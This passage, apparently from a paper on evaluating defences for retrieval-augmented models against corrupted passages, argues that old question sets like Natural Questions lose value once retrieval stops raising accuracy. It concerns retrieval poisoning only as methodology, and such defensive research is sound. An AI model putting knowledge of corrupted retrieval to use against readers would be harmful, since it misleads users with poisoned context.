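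These concerns matter little for tests of the retriever alone, which can keep using the Natural Questions corpus. For tests of answers on a current model, the main claim should rest on results from new questions, with an old set as a check. A team can decide when to drop an old set by comparing the model's accuracy with uncorrupted passages and with no passages. If the passages don't raise accuracy, a defence has no gain from retrieval to protect on that set. By this rule, Natural Questions was already unsuitable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, since Wang and colleagues found that passages lowered the model's accuracy on it.
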